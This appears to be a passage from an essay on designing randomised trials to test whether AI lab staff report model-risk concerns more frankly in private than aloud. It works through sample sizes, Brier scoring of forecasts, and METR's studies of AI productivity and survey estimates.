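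Candor is harder to check because a lab has no record of its staff's opinions, though it often knows what they have read. Suppose 40 people have read a test result showing that a safeguard fails in long conversations. The lab could ask half of them aloud and half privately what worries them about the model, and count how many mention the failure. If far more people mention it privately, some of those asked aloud were probably holding back. The people deciding on the release should already know about the failure, so that their decision doesn't depend on whether anyone mentions it.

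### A trial inside a lab

No published trial seems to compare private with open answers among AI lab staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan by xAI to survey employees about future capability gains and benchmark results. But a survey can't show what difference privacy makes if everyone answers under the same conditions.

In a trial, everyone would read the same risk report and watch the same recorded briefing, including any opinion from the lab's leaders. The lab would randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first group would answer aloud in front of colleagues, the second would write to an outside collector under their own names, and the third would write anonymously. All three groups would get the same question, and the lab would decide beforehand what counts as serious concern, such as an estimate of 20% or more.

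*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with freelancers on Upwork, also changed only what others would see. Workers chose a statement for their public feedback, which future employers could read. The researcher told some of them that it would also show whether they had used more or less AI than average. This gave them more reason to choose a statement about confidence in their own judgement, which was otherwise relatively unpopular. The choice had real consequences, as does an answer given in front of one's manager.

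The number of people a lab needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. To detect a rise from 10% to 25% on those terms, a rough formula for the number in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

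The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 100 people per group, so a trial with three groups needs about 300. If the lab wants to test all three pairs of groups without raising the overall chance of a false alarm, it needs about 130 people in each group.

Comparing the two private groups with each other could take far more people. If 25% voice serious concern under their own names and 30% do so anonymously, the lab would need about 1,250 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A trial of 300 people that finds no difference would therefore be only weak evidence that anonymity doesn't help.

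These figures assume that answers are independent, which isn't true when people hear each other speak. If 100 people answer aloud in one room and the first few happen to be relaxed, the rest may follow, and the lab would learn only how that one meeting went. Ten meetings of ten people would be better, but if answers within a meeting have a correlation of 0.1, the lab would still need about 190 speakers to match the precision of 100 independent answers.

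The people who speak will also learn from each other, so a gap between the groups could reflect persuasion as well as fear. Asking each speaker for a private answer afterwards would help separate the two, and would give anyone who kept quiet a chance to warn the lab before the release.

### What a smaller lab can do

A lab with 90 suitable staff could put only 30 in each group. If the true shares were 10% and 25%, it would have about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80% chance, the shares would need to be 10% and roughly 40%. Finding no difference therefore wouldn't show that people are as frank in public as in private.

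Asking each person to answer both aloud and privately requires fewer people, because everyone serves as their own comparison. If everyone who voices concern aloud also does so privately, and another 15% voice it only privately, the lab needs about 50 people instead of 200. If 20% voice concern only privately and 5% only aloud, perhaps because their colleagues expect it, the lab needs about 85.

When people answer the same question aloud and in writing, whichever answer they give first can affect the second. The lab can randomly choose who writes first and compare the two groups. This design works only if the written answers are confidential rather than anonymous, because linking an answer to something a person said aloud would identify her.

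A small group can also answer many questions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers but randomised 246 of their tasks, allowing AI tools on some and not on others. A lab could ask 16 people 12 questions each about a model and randomly choose which questions they answer aloud. The resulting 192 answers would provide less information than answers from 192 different people, because someone who worries about one safeguard often worries about the others.

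Another option is to repeat the trial at each release and reassign people to groups each time. With 90 staff, four releases would produce 120 answers per group. But people's experiences in one round will affect their answers in later ones. If the safety team ignored the first set of private answers, staff may not bother to write much in the second.

Several labs could run the same trial and have an outside collector combine the results. METR has said it would be valuable to repeat its survey of AI use inside major AI companies with a consistent method, and the same argument applies here. Each lab should randomise its own staff, so that differences between labs don't get confused with the effect of privacy. Each lab should also publish its own result, because if staff at one lab sound 15 points more worried in private and staff at another sound 15 points less worried, the average would wrongly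 suggest that privacy makes no difference.

### When staff talk to each other

Colleagues are likely to discuss a trial about a model they all work on, which can make privacy look less useful than it is. Suppose half of the people in a private group hear that everyone who spoke called the model safe, and so they write what they would have said aloud. The share of the group reporting serious concern would fall from 25% to 17.5%. The lab would then need about 330 people in each group, more than three times as many as before, to distinguish that share from the 10% who report serious concern aloud.

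Talk between the two groups can also exaggerate the difference. If people who have to answer aloud learn that others can answer anonymously, they may conclude that speaking is dangerous and become more guarded than in an ordinary meeting.

The simplest precaution is to have all three groups answer within the same hour, before people can discuss their answers. If that isn't possible, the lab could assign whole teams to a group, since people talk mostly to their own team. This requires more people, because teammates tend to hold similar views. The lab can also ask afterwards what each person had heard, but it shouldn't simply drop those who had heard something. They may be better connected or more worried than the rest, and removing them would make the groups less alike.

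### Scoring forecasts against events

To find out whether private answers are more accurate, a lab has to ask about events that will either happen or not within a few months. It could ask staff how likely it is that outside testers will break a particular safeguard by 30 June, or that the lab will report a critical safety incident to the state of California by then. Somebody outside the lab should write down what counts as breaking the safeguard before anyone answers, and judge afterwards whether it happened.

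Changes in productivity are harder to use for this purpose because experts may still disagree about the answer later. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, so a staff estimate of two times could be close to the truth or far from it.

The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. The lab counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts that number from the forecast and squares the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance that testers will break a safeguard, and another gives 2%. If testers break it, the first person scores (0.20 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second scores 0.96. If the safeguard holds, they score 0.04 and 0.0004.

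The lab can learn very little from one event about who is the better forecaster, so it should average each person's scores over several. For example, if two people forecast whether testers will break each of ten safeguards, and one says 2% every time while the other says 20%, the lab should compare their average scores across all ten.

| Safeguards broken, out of ten | Average score for 2% | Average score for 20% |
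|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.040 |
| One | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| Two | 0.192 | 0.160 |

A single extra break changes which of them did better. Adding staff wouldn't solve this, because everyone is forecasting the same ten events. A lab would probably need dozens of events, collected over several releases, to show that one way of answering produces better forecasts.

The table also shows why a more candid answer can be less accurate. Suppose an engineer privately believes each safeguard has a 2% chance of failing, but says 20% aloud because her colleagues are alarmed. If testers break two, her spoken forecasts score better than her private ones.

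The score itself gives people no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect the best (lowest) average score, 0.09, if she writes 10%. She can expect 0.096 if she writes 2% and 0.13 if she writes 30%. But a lab that rewards good scores should avoid giving a single prize to the best forecaster, because people may then gamble on extreme answers to stand out. It should also leave out anyone who can cause the event, such as a tester whose job is to break the safeguard.

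The lab can score anonymous answers too, because it only needs to know which group they came from. But it should score every group the same way, either by averaging the members' scores or by scoring the group's average forecast. A group's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, so mixing the two methods would favour the group scored on its average forecast.

A forecast can score poorly because the lab acted on it. If an engineer gives a safeguard a 60% chance of failing and the lab then repairs it, the safeguard may hold and her forecast will look poor. The question should therefore specify the version of the safeguard, and the lab should cancel the question if it changes that version.

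The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small risks. When nothing happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% score 0.000001 and 0.0001, although the second forecast is ten times the first. A lab can't wait for catastrophes to find out who was right about them, and people who are good at predicting broken safeguards may not be good at predicting rarer, more severe events.

### Sincere answers can be wrong

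The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had little obvious reason to hide what they thought, yet most of their estimates were wrong about whether AI tools sped up or slowed down their work. They had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They predicted that AI tools would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

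Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers misjudged the work even after doing it themselves, so more privacy would probably not have corrected their answers. The trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, is one reason METR gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 staff.

The 19% figure was measured with tools that are now old, and a second METR trial has since found signs that AI speeds developers up. The trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers (METR, 2026). Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and an estimated 4% less among the 47 new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no change or a small slowdown.

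METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

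A lab's trial of private answers could fail for the same reason. If the people who most dread speaking up skip the meeting, the trial will make speaking up look easier than it is. The lab should assign people to groups before they decide whether to take part, and publish how many in each group didn't answer.

In November 2026, METR piloted a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. In METR's *Notes* in July, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as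 productive, based on the company's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

Surveys still tend to give higher figures than experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers in three ways how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for how much AI had changed their speed was 3 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may not be typical.

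METR examined the answers of seven people who had estimated the change in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR suggested that their knowledge of the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to correct too far. It also suggested that they may have had different kinds of work, or fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

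Conformity could be another explanation. METR is known for finding that people overrate AI's help, so an employee there might feel awkward reporting a large benefit. A trial that randomly assigned METR's staff to answer privately or aloud could test this, but it wouldn't show whose estimates were right.

If knowing about past mistakes did make METR's staff more realistic, a lab might improve its forecasts by showing each person how their own earlier forecasts turned out. It should do this privately, through the collector, because if everyone can see who has the best record, the others may start copying that person's estimates.
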